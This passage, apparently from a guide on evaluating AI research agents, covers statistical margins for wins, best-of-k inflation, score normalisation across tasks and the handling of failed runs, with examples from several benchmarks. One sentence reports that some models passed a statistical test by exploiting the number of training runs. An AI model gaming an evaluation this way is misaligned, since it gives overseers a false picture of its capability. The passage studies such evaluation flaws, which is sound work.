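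A margin also rejects some real improvements. If the agent's program is truly better by 2 $s$, a single training run will clear the margin for $m = 5$ only 57% of the time. Evaluators who can retrain the agent's final program should do so. With $n$ runs of the agent's program, the margin becomes

$$1.645 \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With five runs of each program, the threshold is 1.04 $s$, and the same improvement passes 94% of the time. Each set of five runs trains the same finished program five times, which takes far fewer resources than five new attempts by the agent.

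Prime Intellect's threshold of 3.27859 works in a similar way, with 3.28 as a fixed target. A program whose true average is exactly 3.28 has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single training runs. In earlier experiments, some models passed the statistical test by exploiting the number of training runs. That number is now fixed at eight, and the agent cannot change the seeds. An agent could still submit many different programs. If 100 of them had a true average of exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass is about 10%.

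ResearchGym's definition of a win makes a margin over the baseline optional and doesn't specify its size. The margin matters in the continual-learning task, where the baseline's accuracy is 86.75%, with a spread of 0.35, and the reference solution's is 88.01%. The results tables label the spread a standard deviation, but the task description asks for standard errors over three runs. For a comparison of two three-run averages, the margin is 0.47 points if 0.35 is a standard deviation and 0.81 if it is a standard error. The reference solution beats the baseline by only 1.26 points.

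#### When the agent submits only predictions

If the agent submits a file of predictions, the evaluators have no program to retrain. They can still compare the agent and the baseline item by item to check whether the agent's lead could be due to the particular test items.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. Only the agent is right on 60 of them, and only the baseline is right on 45. The two are both right or both wrong on the rest, so those items don't affect the comparison. The agent leads by 15 items, or 1.5 percentage points. If the two were equally good, each of the 105 items that only one got right would be like a coin toss, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √105, or about 10.2 items. Keeping the false-win rate to 5% requires a lead of about 17 items, so a lead of 15 is slightly too small to count as a win.

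This check covers only the choice of test items. It cannot show whether the same agent's model would score as well after retraining.

### ResearchGym's one win, on two metrics

The GPT-5 agent's only win in ResearchGym was on the time-series task, where the goal is to find a better way to explain a model's predictions. The metric is how much a prediction changes when the evaluators replace the data points that the explanation ranks as most important. They calculate it once with average values as replacements and once with zeros.

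The agent's method measured each point's contribution to the gap between the predicted category and its closest rival. It then smoothed the results and kept only the positive ones. The run's score on the first metric fluctuated, from 0.231 after five hours to 0.054 after seven and 0.589 after nine.

| | Average values | Zeros | Mean of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.557 |
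| Baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 | 0.511 |
| Agent divided by baseline | 1.315 | 0.916 | 1.091 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues report an improvement of 11.5%. Averaging the two ratios gives this figure:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.589}{0.448} + \frac{0.525}{0.573}\right) \approx 1.115$$

However, their definition of a task's main score averages the raw metrics first, which gives a smaller improvement of about 9%:

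$$\frac{(0.589 + 0.525)/2}{(0.448 + 0.573)/2} \approx 1.091$$

The run wins either way, but on other tasks averaging the ratios and averaging the raw scores could give different results. Suppose a run scores 0.60 against the baseline's 0.50 on one metric, and 95 against 100 on another. The ratios are 1.20 and 0.95, which average 1.075, so the run wins. But the run's raw scores average 47.8 against the baseline's 50.25, so it loses, because the metric with the larger numbers dominates the average.

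Averaging ratios has a different problem, since the run and the baseline can each appear to beat the other. If a run doubles the baseline's score on one metric and halves it on the other, its average ratio is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, an apparent gain of 25%. But dividing the baseline's scores by the run's also gives an average of 1.25. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ratios, is 1 in both cases, a tie. For the ResearchGym run, the geometric mean is about 1.10.

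Avanesyan and colleagues use a geometric mean for a related reason in their two tasks about the Sun's magnetic field. An agent could reproduce the observed light well while getting the underlying physical quantities wrong. Because a geometric mean multiplies the component scores, a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on the other.

Noise is unlikely to explain the ResearchGym run's lead on the first metric. The run's score had a spread of 0.036 across five splits of the data. Even if this is the uncertainty of the final score, the margin for $m = 1$ is 0.084, and the run led by 0.141. The loss on the second metric is less certain, because the run was behind by 0.048, which is within the margin of 0.051 given by the baseline's published spread of 0.022.

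The rule for combining metrics can change the win rate. On the image–text retrieval task, the best run scored 70.0 against the baseline's 69.9 on one metric, and 58.95 against 60.65 on the other. When the metrics are averaged, this run loses, and the agent has one win in 15 runs. If beating the baseline on any metric were enough, this run would also count, and the agent would have at least two wins. If a run had to beat the baseline on every metric, the agent would have no wins.

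If the two metrics vary independently, a retrained copy of the baseline would win 75% of the time under the rule that requires a lead on at least one metric, and 25% of the time under the rule that requires a lead on both.

Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before testing. A sensible rule is to pick a main metric and count a run as a win if it beats the baseline by more than the margin on that metric and doesn't trail by more than the margin on any other. If the average-value metric were the main one, the time-series run would narrowly count as a win.

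### Winning runs, winning tasks and winning groups of agents

"Agents beat the baseline on 40% of tasks" can describe quite different results. It may mean that one agent wins 40% of its runs, that it wins at least once on 40% of the tasks, or that somebody in a group of agents does. The formula for repeated attempts to complete a task also applies to wins. If $p$ is the chance of winning one run, the chance of at least one win in $k$ independent runs is

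$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent that wins 20% of its runs has a 48.8% chance of winning at least once in three. If four equally good agents make three runs each, the chance that at least one of the 12 runs wins is 93.1%. An evaluator could therefore report 20%, 49% or 93% for the same agents, depending on whether the evaluator counts wins per run, per agent or per group of four agents.

| Chance that one run wins | At least one win in 3 runs | At least one win in 12 runs |
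|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 93.1% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.98% |

The 5% false-win rate applies to a single run. If the evaluators look for any win among 12 runs on each task, almost half the tasks will appear to have one even if no agent improved anything. To prevent this, they can raise the margin for $m = 5$ from 1.8 $s$ to about 2.9 $s$, or retrain the apparent winner with new seeds and count only the new scores. Retraining is usually better because it also corrects the inflated score of a lucky winner.

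In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent won 1 of 15 runs (6.7%), but 1 of 5 tasks (20%) when the best of three runs counted for each task. The gap between the two rates is much wider in AIRS-Bench, where Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents at least 10 times on each of 20 tasks. At least one run exceeded the published best on four tasks (20%), but they report that 1.58% of "agent-task combinations" did. The unit is more likely to be runs, because 1.58% of the 280 combinations is 4.4, which is not a whole number, while 1.58% of 2,800 runs is about 44.

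If every run had the same 1.58% chance of winning, a task's 140 runs would include at least one win 89% of the time, and agents would have beaten the published best on about 18 of the 20 tasks. They beat it on only four. About 8% of runs on those four tasks won, assuming the figure of 44 wins is right, and no run won on the other 16. The formula therefore works for one task at a time, because applying it to a win rate averaged over easy and hard tasks overstates how well best-of-k would do.

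In AGENT4SCI, at least one of four agents beat the best published result on each of the 20 benchmarks, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result on nine benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 on six, Gemini 3.1 Pro on three and Codex on two.

Chance alone could produce a high count here. Suppose all four agents had submitted retrained copies of the baseline. If the baseline's score were known exactly, at least one copy would beat it on 94% of the benchmarks, or nearly 19 of 20. If the score came from a single baseline run, at least one copy would beat it on 80%, or 16 of 20.

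Many of the gains that Zhong and colleagues found are clearly too large to be explained by variation in the baseline's scores. On a test of finding cones in images of Mars, Opus raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4 by switching to another type of detector. But the best gains on three benchmarks were only 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.5%, and readers can't tell whether those are wins without knowing the spread of the baseline's scores.

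STEMBench counts wins over the expert method in two ways, using the same runs. At least one model's three-run average beat the expert method on seven tasks, and at least one single run beat it on nine. One of the two extra tasks is to identify autism from brain scans, where the best run scored 0.314 and the expert method 0.312, a gap that could easily be noise. The other is to estimate the settings of a simulated brain circuit, where the best run scored 0.583 and the expert method 0.515. That lead is larger, but it still comes from the best of 24 runs, and no model averaged more than 0.42.

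Best-of-k is also hard to interpret when $k$ or the time limit depends on the results. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, picked the best after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. Claude Fable 5 improved from 3,010 steps after one day to 2,726 after almost nine. This procedure is reasonable for finding the best result an agent can achieve, and 19 of the 20 combinations of model and harness beat the baseline. But it doesn't measure how often a single run would beat the baseline. To measure that, evaluators need to count every run at the same time limit, including those they stopped early.

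## Putting scores from different tasks on one scale

Scores from different tasks need a common unit before they can be averaged, although wins can be counted without one. The 90 tasks in *NatureBench* have 81 different primary metrics, including some where a lower score is better.

Averaging raw scores can put agents in the wrong order even when every task has the same metric. CheMixHub, a benchmark in AGENT4SCI, has three tasks (smells, fuel octane and polymer conductivity), all scored by mean absolute error. Averaged over the tasks, the error is 1.679 for the baseline, 1.506 for Codex and 1.439 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet looks better. But Zhong and colleagues also averaged the percentage improvement over the baseline on each task, and by that measure Codex improved by 15.4% and Sonnet by 8.9%. Octane probably has the largest errors and so dominates the raw average.

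### One example, six conversions

Suppose a task is scored by accuracy. Guessing gets 0.50, the baseline 0.90, the reference solution 0.92, and a perfect program 1.00. Agent A scores 0.91 and agent B scores 0.85, so only A beats the baseline. On a second task, guessing again gets 0.50, the baseline 0.60, and the reference solution 0.80, while A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.77.

| Conversion | A, first task | B, first task | A, mean of both | B, mean of both |
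|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the reference | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | **0.94** |
| Relative change from the baseline | +1.1% | −5.6% | +8.9% | **+11.4%** |
| Position between baseline and reference | 0.50 | −2.50 | **0.50** | −0.83 |
| Position between guessing and perfect | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 | **0.62** |
| Logarithmic distance to a perfect score, from 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.747 | **0.752** |
| Bounded reward map, with zero at the baseline | 0.32 | 0 | **0.31** | 0.22 |

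On the first task A is ahead in every row, because all six conversions keep the order of the raw scores. When the evaluators average over tasks, the choice of conversion affects the ranking. B leads in four rows, and A leads in the two that measure progress in units of the gap between baseline and reference. That gap is only 0.02 on the first task, so A's small gain there converts to a large score.

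### Ratios and percentages

ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the reference score. This ratio is easy to explain, and it works well when a score of zero means that the agent achieved nothing. In most research tasks, though, the baseline already scores above zero. In ResearchGym's continual-learning task, the GPT-5 agent's best accuracy is 0.91 of the reference, but the supplied baseline's is 0.99. On a scale with the baseline at 0 and the reference at 1, the same run would score −5.0.

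The ratio also depends on how the evaluators express the metric. B's accuracy of 0.85 is 92% of the reference's 0.92. If they use error rates instead, B has 0.15 and the reference has 0.08. Lower error is better, so they divide the reference's rate by B's and get 53%.

Zhong and colleagues measure relative change from the baseline:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{s - b}{\lvert b \rvert}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score and $b$ is the baseline's, and the sign flips for metrics where lower is better. The sign of the result shows whether the agent did better or worse than the baseline, which the ratio to the reference does not show. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven machine-learning tasks for a single graphics card, averages nearly the same quantity.

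The size of the percentage is harder to interpret, because it depends on how low the baseline was. Opus's cone detector for images of Mars raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4, a gain of 84%. The same 13.9 points from a baseline of 70 would have been a gain of 20%. The percentage also depends on whether lower or higher scores are better. An error that can't go below zero can improve by at most 100%, while a score without a ceiling can improve by any amount. On the power-grid benchmark PFDelta, Opus cut the loss by 64.4%. If the benchmark had reported one divided by the loss, the same result would have been a gain of about 180%.

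### NatureBench's long negative tail

NatureBench measures relative change from the published best, which it calls the relative gap:

$$g = \pm\frac{m - m_{\text{best}}}{\lvert m_{\text{best}} \rvert}$$

The sign is positive when a higher score $m$ is better and negative when a lower score is better, and $g = 0$ always means the agent matched the published result.

Suppose the published method makes errors on 1% of cases and the agent on 10%. Calculated from error rates, the gap is −(0.10 − 0.01) / 0.01 = −9. Calculated from accuracies, it is (0.90 − 0.99) / 0.99 = −0.09. The first gap is about a hundred times the second, even though the agent's work is the same. A gap of −9 is also far worse than the −1 an agent gets for submitting nothing.

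A few such tasks can distort an average. Across the twelve agents, the median gap runs from −0.007 to −0.40, while the mean runs from −2.02 to −11.76. Claude Opus 4.7 has the best median (−0.007) but only the sixth-best mean (−4.54). Claude Opus 4.6 has the best mean, but its median is −0.061. The benchmark's developers audited every task with an extreme gap, found no errors, and decided to rely on how often an agent matches the published result and how often it exceeds it by more than 10%.

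No agent can raise the second count on a task where scores can't exceed 1 and the published result is above 0.909, because beating that result by 10% would require a score above 1. This may be one reason why, on the relational-reasoning tasks, ten of the twelve agents match the published result 60% of the time and none ever exceeds it by 10%.

### Position between two anchors

Measuring from a fixed lower point removes the dependence on zero:

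$$\text{position} = \frac{s - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

The lower anchor gets 0 and the upper one gets 1. The formula also works when lower is better, since both differences change sign.

Anchors cause trouble when they are too close together or too far apart. When they are close, noise is large relative to the gap between them. In ResearchGym's continual-learning task, for example, the baseline's published spread is 28% of the gap between baseline and reference.

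STEMBench has two baselines per task that could serve as anchors for this conversion, but Avanesyan and colleagues don't use the converted score as their headline result. They report raw scores next to both anchors, because a position clipped to the range from 0 to 1 loses information when the anchors are close, as they are on STEMBench's scientifically hardest tasks. On a search for unusual particle collisions, the anchors are 0.003 and 0.221, so a raw gain of 0.01 moves the position by 0.046. On a task about identifying types of brain model, the anchors are 0 and 0.900, so the same gain moves it by 0.011.

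Real differences look small on a scale whose anchors are far apart. Zhou and colleagues put 0 at placeholder predictions and 1 at a perfect score. Codex beat the simple standard models on 14 of their 15 medical tasks, but its mean position on this scale was 0.517, against 0.487 for those models. A reader who saw only the means would probably not guess how consistent the lead was.

Anchors should also stay fixed when new agents are added. The leaderboard of *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with tabular data, gives the best model on each task 1 and the worst 0. Two models that score 0.910 and 0.909 would therefore get 1 and 0 if they were the only ones. If a third model then scored 0.800, the second model's rescaled score would rise from 0 to 0.99.

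Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, avoid this by freezing the comparison group. They turned 1,000 papers into tasks and divide an agent's gain over the paper's method by the spread of scores in a fixed group of frontier agents:

$$\text{FNI} = 100 \sum_c \frac{w_c\,\delta_c}{\sigma_c\,b}$$

For each metric $c$, $\delta_c$ is the gain, $w_c$ is the metric's weight and $\sigma_c$ is the group's spread. The constant $b$ sets the group's average distance from the paper's method to 100. A score of zero means the agent matched the paper's method. Because the group is frozen, later entrants don't change anyone's score. But if the agents in the group scored almost the same on some metric, $\sigma_c$ would be tiny and that metric could dominate the sum.

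### AIRS-Bench's distance to a perfect score

An improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, and so does one from 80% to 90%. A linear scale gives the second ten times the credit. Lupidi and colleagues use a logarithm so that both count the same. If $d$ is the distance between a score and the best possible one, their normalised score is

$$\frac{\log(d_{\text{worst}}/d)}{\log(d_{\text{worst}}/d_{\text{ref}})}$$

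For agent A, with the worst score at 0.50, this is log(0.50/0.09) / log(0.50/0.08) = 0.94.

The logarithm can change how two groups of agents compare. On the five easiest tasks, agents using AIRA-dojo's greedy search averaged 0.67 on the logarithmic scale and those in MLGym averaged 0.41. On a linear scale, the averages were 0.80 and 0.79. The two sets of tasks may differ slightly, because Lupidi and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty separately for each scale. Still, the likely explanation is that both groups got close to the published results and the logarithm magnified the differences that remained.

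The lower anchor, $d_{\text{worst}}$, comes from the worst score that any agent got in any run. In the example, if nobody had scored below B's 0.85, A would get 0.81 and B would get 0. If somebody then submitted a run at 0.50, A would rise to 0.94 and B to 0.66. Another run at 0.10 would raise B to 0.74, even though B's program hadn't changed. Scores from two versions of the leaderboard therefore can't be compared unless the evaluators recalculate the old ones. Replacing the worst score with the score of a fixed trivial solution would solve the problem.

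Scores near the upper end also need care. A perfect score has no finite value on this scale, because its distance is zero, and a perfect score may be impossible for any method. Avanesyan and colleagues put the best achievable result for recognising autism across different brain scanners at about 0.75, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection is 1. Measuring the distance to 1 would make an excellent result on that task look mediocre.

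### AutoResearchExam's reward maps

Bespoke Labs start from the same logarithm when a metric has a best possible value. They measure from a baseline at distance $d_0$ instead of the worst run, and replace negative values with zero:

$$u = \max\left(0, \frac{\log(d_0/d)}{\log(d_0/d_{\text{ref}})}\right), \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{u}{1+u}$$

Matching the reference gives $u = 1$ and a reward of 0.5. Going twice as far gives 0.67 and three times as far 0.75, so an agent can always gain by improving but no task can contribute more than 1. (Some maps start slightly above zero, to leave room for weaker baselines.)

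For metrics without a best value, such as the return in reinforcement learning, $u$ is the score's position between the baseline and the reference. For positive quantities that can span several orders of magnitude, such as throughput, Bespoke Labs takes the base-2 logarithm of one plus that position.

Where the scale puts zero matters as much as the formula. With zero at the 0.90 baseline, A gets 0.32 and B gets 0. AutoResearchExam usually puts zero at a trivial baseline, which here would be guessing, at 0.50. A would then get 0.48 and B 0.40. A reader could easily mistake 0.40 for a result close to the reference, though B did worse than the existing solution.

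### Speedups and percentiles

For speeds and running times, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, derive a logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit, so only the ratio $x$ between the result and the baseline can matter. Credit should also add up: if an agent makes a program twice as fast and then three times faster again, the total credit should equal the credit for a sixfold speedup. In symbols, $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$, and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Setting the reference to 1 gives

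$$\frac{\log(s/b)}{\log(r/b)}$$

where $r$ is the reference's score. If the reference is 4 times as fast as the baseline and the agent 16 times as fast, the agent scores 2. Its linear position would be (16 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 5.

Dong and colleagues tested both the linear and logarithmic scores on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The top 5% of tasks (two contests) contributed 79% of the total with the linear score and 11% with the logarithmic score.

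A percentile is the share of entrants that the agent outscores, so it needs no units or anchors. MLE-bench's medals are thresholds on this kind of ranking. Percentiles don't show how far apart scores are. If 300 of 1,000 contestants submitted small variations of one public solution, a tiny gain in score could lift an agent by 30 percentile points, while a much larger gain higher in the ranking might lift it by one.

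Percentiles depend on the comparison pool too. Dong and colleagues calculated percentiles among AI models and found that adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of all pairs. A closed contest among people has a fixed pool, so new agents don't change it, but placing 80th out of 100 takes more skill against specialists than against beginners.

### What clipping hides

Many evaluators clip converted scores at 0, at 1 or at both. Clipping at 1 hides how far an agent beat the reference. *MELD* (2026), which tests a system of cooperating research agents on 12 tasks, scores each result by its position between the baseline and the best human result, clipped at 0 and 1. On the Titanic task, which is to predict who survived the shipwreck, all five systems beat the best human result and get exactly 1.00, so the task adds the same amount to each system's average and doesn't help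 rank them.

When Dong and colleagues capped ALE-Bench scores at the median human contestant, they could not statistically separate any of the ten best models. When they gave credit beyond that point, the same runs split the ten into three groups. But on MLE-bench, where few runs exceed the reference and medals already separated the leading models, the graded score separated them less well than medals did.

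Without a cap on scores, one task can dominate the average when its anchors are close together. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up software, one expert solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, and that task would have supplied a third of the total uncapped score. Dong and colleagues cap scores at 3, so one of $n$ tasks can add at most $3/n$ to the average. The exact cap mattered little on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reached it. If many runs reach the cap, Dong and colleagues recommend finding a stronger reference rather than adjusting the cap.

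With a lower limit of zero, an agent loses nothing by scoring below the baseline. Suppose an agent takes risks and alternates between 0.5 and −2.5 on the scale from baseline to reference. Its average is −1.0, much worse than resubmitting the baseline, but a floor at zero raises the average to 0.25, which is better than resubmitting it. That floor is reasonable if a person will check each result and can use the baseline when the agent does worse. If nobody will check, losses should count, and evaluators can set the floor at −1 instead, which gives this agent an average of −0.25.

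### Two benchmarks behind half of an average

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best mean improvement in AGENT4SCI, 10.4%. The 20 benchmark results behind it add up to 208.6 percentage points, of which PFDelta supplies 64.4 and Mars-Bench 46.4. Those two make up 53% of the total. Zhong and colleagues also note that a few outsized gains drive Opus's lead, and their full results make it possible to recalculate the averages:

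| Agent | Mean of 20 benchmarks | Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | Median | Mean of the middle ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **10.4%** | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | **6.0%** | **5.9%** | **6.4%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

Opus leads only in the first column. By the median, Codex also moves ahead of Gemini.

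This doesn't make Sonnet the better agent. Opus's gains were real, and dropping an agent's two best results after seeing them is as arbitrary as any other choice made afterwards. On Mars-Bench, three more runs gave between 44.3% and 47.6%. But on PFDelta, three more runs gave 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, because Opus found the decisive change to the training objective in only two of its four runs. If the main results had used the 29.4% run, Opus's overall mean would have been 8.7%, below Sonnet's, and it would have lost first place.

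Outliers barely affect the median, but it ignores the size of all but the middle results. An agent that made breakthroughs on 9 of 20 tasks and scored zero on the other 11 would have a median of zero. The median would also be zero if those nine results were disasters. The mean of the middle half of the results, which MELD reports along with the mean and median, uses more of the data than the median and still leaves out both extremes.

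Ranking agents on each task avoids having to convert their scores to a common scale. Zhou and colleagues found nearly identical mean scores for Codex (0.517) and Autoresearch (0.518), but Codex had the better average rank over the 15 tasks, 1.60 to 1.80. It was ahead more often, by amounts too small to show in the mean. Lupidi and colleagues similarly calculate chess-style Elo ratings by comparing which agent did better on each task. With greedy search, o3-mini has the highest rating of any agent, although gpt-oss-120b has a slightly higher normalised score.

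### Which tasks carry the weight

Most evaluators give every task the same weight, but converting the scores also weights the tasks, because a task on which converted scores differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they are close. In AGENT4SCI, Opus's total lead over Sonnet across all 20 benchmarks is 16.4 percentage points. Opus leads by 25.4 points on PFDelta alone, so Sonnet is ahead on the other 19 combined. Evaluators can find such cases quickly by recalculating the ranking with each task left out in turn.

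Grouping tasks also changes how much each one counts toward the overall average. Zhong and colleagues average within each benchmark first, so one of CheMixHub's three tasks counts a third as much as a benchmark with a single task. STEMBench has twelve tasks, including five in neuroscience and three in astrophysics. Neuroscience makes up 42% of the average if every task counts equally, but 33% if every field does. One of the eight models that Avanesyan and colleagues tested won five of the twelve tasks but didn't have the best average in any field.

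The type of average also determines how much a weak part of a task counts. *JANUS* (2026) uses the scoring method of another benchmark, MLS-Bench, which sets the worst baseline to 0 and the best to 0.5, then takes a geometric mean, as STEMBench does for its tasks about the Sun. But averages that penalize low scores more heavily can hide differences between agents. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, in which failed tasks dominate, and Dong and colleagues could not separate any of the benchmark's seven models with it. With an ordinary average of converted scores, the models fell into at least four groups.

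### Choosing a conversion

| Purpose | Suitable conversion | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing agents on a handful of tasks | None: raw scores beside the baseline and reference | Readers have to judge each task themselves |
| Measuring progress beyond existing work | Position between baseline and reference, with limits such as −1 and 3 | Tasks where the gap between anchors is close to the noise |
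| Comparing speeds, running times or losses | Logarithm of the ratio to the baseline, capped | Values at or below zero |
| Comparing accuracies close to the ceiling | Logarithmic distance to the best achievable score, from a fixed trivial solution | Ceilings that no method can reach |
| Scoring an agent while it works | Bounded reward map | Where zero lies |
| Comparing agents with people | Percentile in a closed contest | Crowded leaderboards and weak fields |
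| Finding the largest advances | Relative change, listed task by task | Low baselines, which inflate the percentages |

Evaluators should fix the anchors, limits and weights before testing, and publish the raw scores so that others can try a different conversion. When comparing research agents against a baseline, the position between baseline and reference is usually the most informative score, because zero and one have the same meaning on every task. If the reference is barely better than the baseline, it's safer to report that task separately than to divide by a gap that could be noise. Evaluators can also calculate a second conversion and a median in minutes. If the leader changes, as it does in AGENT4SCI, the agents have different strengths, and evaluators should list the tasks behind each agent's lead instead of naming a winner.

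## Comparing agents when some runs have no score

All the conversions in the previous section start from a score, but a failed run doesn't have one. Evaluators can count it as zero, leave it out of the average, or assign it another value. In one ResearchGym comparison of three agents, each of these choices produces a different winner.

### How completion and quality multiply

Suppose an agent makes $N$ runs, not counting void ones, and $V$ of them are valid. If failed runs count as zero, they add nothing to the total, so the average over all runs is

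$$\text{all-runs mean} = \frac{\text{sum of valid scores}}{N} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{\text{sum of valid scores}}{V}$$

The first factor is the completion rate and the second is the valid-runs mean. Wins work the same way, because only a valid run can win:

$$\text{win rate} = \text{completion rate} \times \text{win rate among valid runs}$$

ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent produced valid primary results in 12 of 15 runs (80%) and won one of those 12 (8.3%), so its win rate over all runs was 0.80 × 0.083 = 0.067. The strongest MLE-bench agent of 2024 had a medal rate of 16.9% and a completion rate of 82.8%, so about 20% of its valid submissions earned a medal.

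Very different agents can have the same all-runs mean. Lupidi and colleagues report each agent's completion rate and all-runs mean in AIRS-Bench. Dividing the all-runs mean by the completion rate gives the valid-runs mean.

| AIRS-Bench agent | Valid runs | All-runs mean | Valid-runs mean | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral, greedy search | 50.0% | 0.179 | 0.36 | 908 |
| o3-mini, single attempt | 64.0% | 0.171 | 0.27 | 947 |
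| GPT-4o, MLGym | 79.5% | 0.178 | 0.22 | 978 |
| gpt-oss-120b, single attempt | 32.5% | 0.161 | 0.50 | 857 |
| gpt-oss-120b, greedy search | 80.0% | 0.402 | 0.50 | 1122 |
| o3-mini, greedy search | 85.6% | 0.391 | 0.46 | 1146 |
| CWM, MLGym | 91.0% | 0.302 | 0.33 | 1076 |

The first three agents have almost the same all-runs mean. Devstral produces a result only half the time, but its results are much better than GPT-4o's. CWM has the highest completion rate of all 14 agents, but gpt-oss-120b with greedy search has a mean a third higher despite failing more than twice as often. Lupidi and colleagues suggest that agents that take risks may do better.

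#### When tasks have equal weight

Multiplying the completion rate by the mean score of valid runs gives the exact mean with failures counted as zero only if every run has the same weight in all three numbers. In Auto-MD-bench, AI Scientist v2, an agent that works through a fixed series of experimental stages, had 33 valid runs out of 45 (73.3%). Zhou and colleagues report a mean of 0.467 for its valid runs and 0.355 with failures counted as zero, but 0.733 × 0.467 is 0.342.

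The figures don't match because Zhou and colleagues average the valid runs within each task and then weight all tasks equally, so a task with one valid run counts as much as a task with three. If each valid run counts equally instead, the valid-runs mean is 0.484, and 0.733 × 0.484 gives the expected 0.355.

With equal task weights, the all-runs mean has an extra term. If $c_t$ is the completion rate on task $t$ and $v_t$ is the valid-runs mean on that task, then

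$$\text{mean of } c_t v_t = (\text{mean of } c_t) \times (\text{mean of } v_t) + \text{covariance of } c_t \text{ and } v_t$$

The covariance is positive if the agent finishes more often on the tasks where it scores well. Here it is 0.013, mostly from the three sepsis prediction tasks. AI Scientist v2 completed 4 of 9 runs on those tasks, with an average score of 0.18, and 29 of 36 runs on the other twelve, with an average of 0.54.

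### Why finished runs can flatter an unreliable agent

Suppose two agents each make ten runs on easy tasks and ten on hard ones. Agent A finishes all 20 and scores 0.80 on the easy tasks and 0.30 on the hard ones, for a mean of 0.55. Agent B scores 0.70 on the easy tasks and 0.20 on the hard ones, so it is worse at both. But it finishes nine easy runs and only two hard ones, and its valid-runs mean is

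$$\frac{9 \times 0.70 + 2 \times 0.20}{11} \approx 0.61$$

B appears better because most of its hard runs are missing from the average. With failures as zero, its mean is 0.34.

This kind of selection may explain why, in AIRS-Bench, greedy search raised gpt-oss-120b's all-runs mean from 0.16 to 0.40 but left its valid-runs mean at 0.50. A single attempt probably succeeded only on the easier tasks in most cases, while the search also produced results on harder ones, which kept the valid-runs mean from rising. The improvement is therefore not visible in the valid runs alone.

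Selection can also happen within a task. If an agent crashes whenever it tries an ambitious method, its valid runs will use only simple methods. If it submits only when its validation score looks good, its valid runs will include only its successes.

Clinical trials have a similar problem when they measure quality of life and some patients die. If a treatment kills the frailest patients, the survivors may look healthier than the patients in the other group. Trials therefore usually follow the intention-to-treat principle, which keeps every patient in their assigned group, but the researchers still have to decide how to handle the missing measurements.

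#### From last place to first

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model to read a program and predict its output, including error messages and the validation score, without running it. They used the predictions to guide AIDE, a research agent that repeatedly writes, runs and revises programs. They tested AIDE alone and with five ways of using the predictions, giving each version three 12-hour runs on 17 MLE-bench tasks. The score is the percentage of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats, and failed runs count as zero. The table's means for valid runs are the published means divided by the completion rates.

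| How AIDE uses the predictions | Valid runs | All-runs mean | Valid-runs mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB: picks the best predicted score, with a bonus for uncertainty | 98.0% | **52.1** | 53.1 |
| Sequential: revises each program using its predicted output | 100% | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Best-of-N: picks the best predicted score | 94.1% | 50.2 | 53.3 |
| Fusion: combines several programs into a new one | 100% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
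| Pairwise: compares programs two at a time | 90.2% | 47.1 | 52.2 |
| Not at all | 84.3% | 45.4 | **53.8** |

AIDE on its own has the lowest mean across all runs but the highest across valid runs. Its lead among valid runs is too small to show that it writes better programs, but a paper that left out failed runs could have reported that none of the five methods helped.

Ko and colleagues also examined the cause of such a reversal in an earlier set of eight-hour runs. UCB scored higher than Fusion on valid runs (51.1 to 49.1) but lower when failures counted as zero (45.1 to 47.2). They matched the runs by task and random seed and found 44 pairs in which both versions had a valid result. On those pairs, the two scored almost the same, 52.1 and 52.2.

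UCB had a higher mean over valid runs than Fusion because it failed on tasks where all the agents scored low. Its six failures were on cleaning up document images, identifying birds and detecting toxic comments, where no version of AIDE averaged above the 37th percentile. Fusion produced a valid result in five of those six cases. Cases where only one of the two had a valid result accounted for 2.0 points of Fusion's 2.1-point overall lead.

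#### What the valid-runs mean is good for

The valid-runs mean can help show why an agent did badly. All 12 of AI Scientist v2's failures in Auto-MD-bench were format errors, such as wrong columns or patient identifiers, although the agent had a program for checking the format. When failures count as zero, it scores 0.355 and AIDE scores 0.474. Its valid-runs mean of 0.467 is almost the same as AIDE's, which suggests that its main weakness is submitting valid predictions rather than building models.

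A comparison on selected tasks supports this. On the six tasks where all three of AI Scientist v2's runs were valid, both agents average about 0.50, and so do Zhou and colleagues' simple baseline models.

Missing scores can also change how many tasks an agent wins. AI Scientist v2's average beats the simple models on eight of the 15 tasks if only valid runs count, but on four if failures count as zero. Codex and Autoresearch, which had no failures, each win 14 under either rule, with a mean lead of only 0.03.

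### One set of results, three winners

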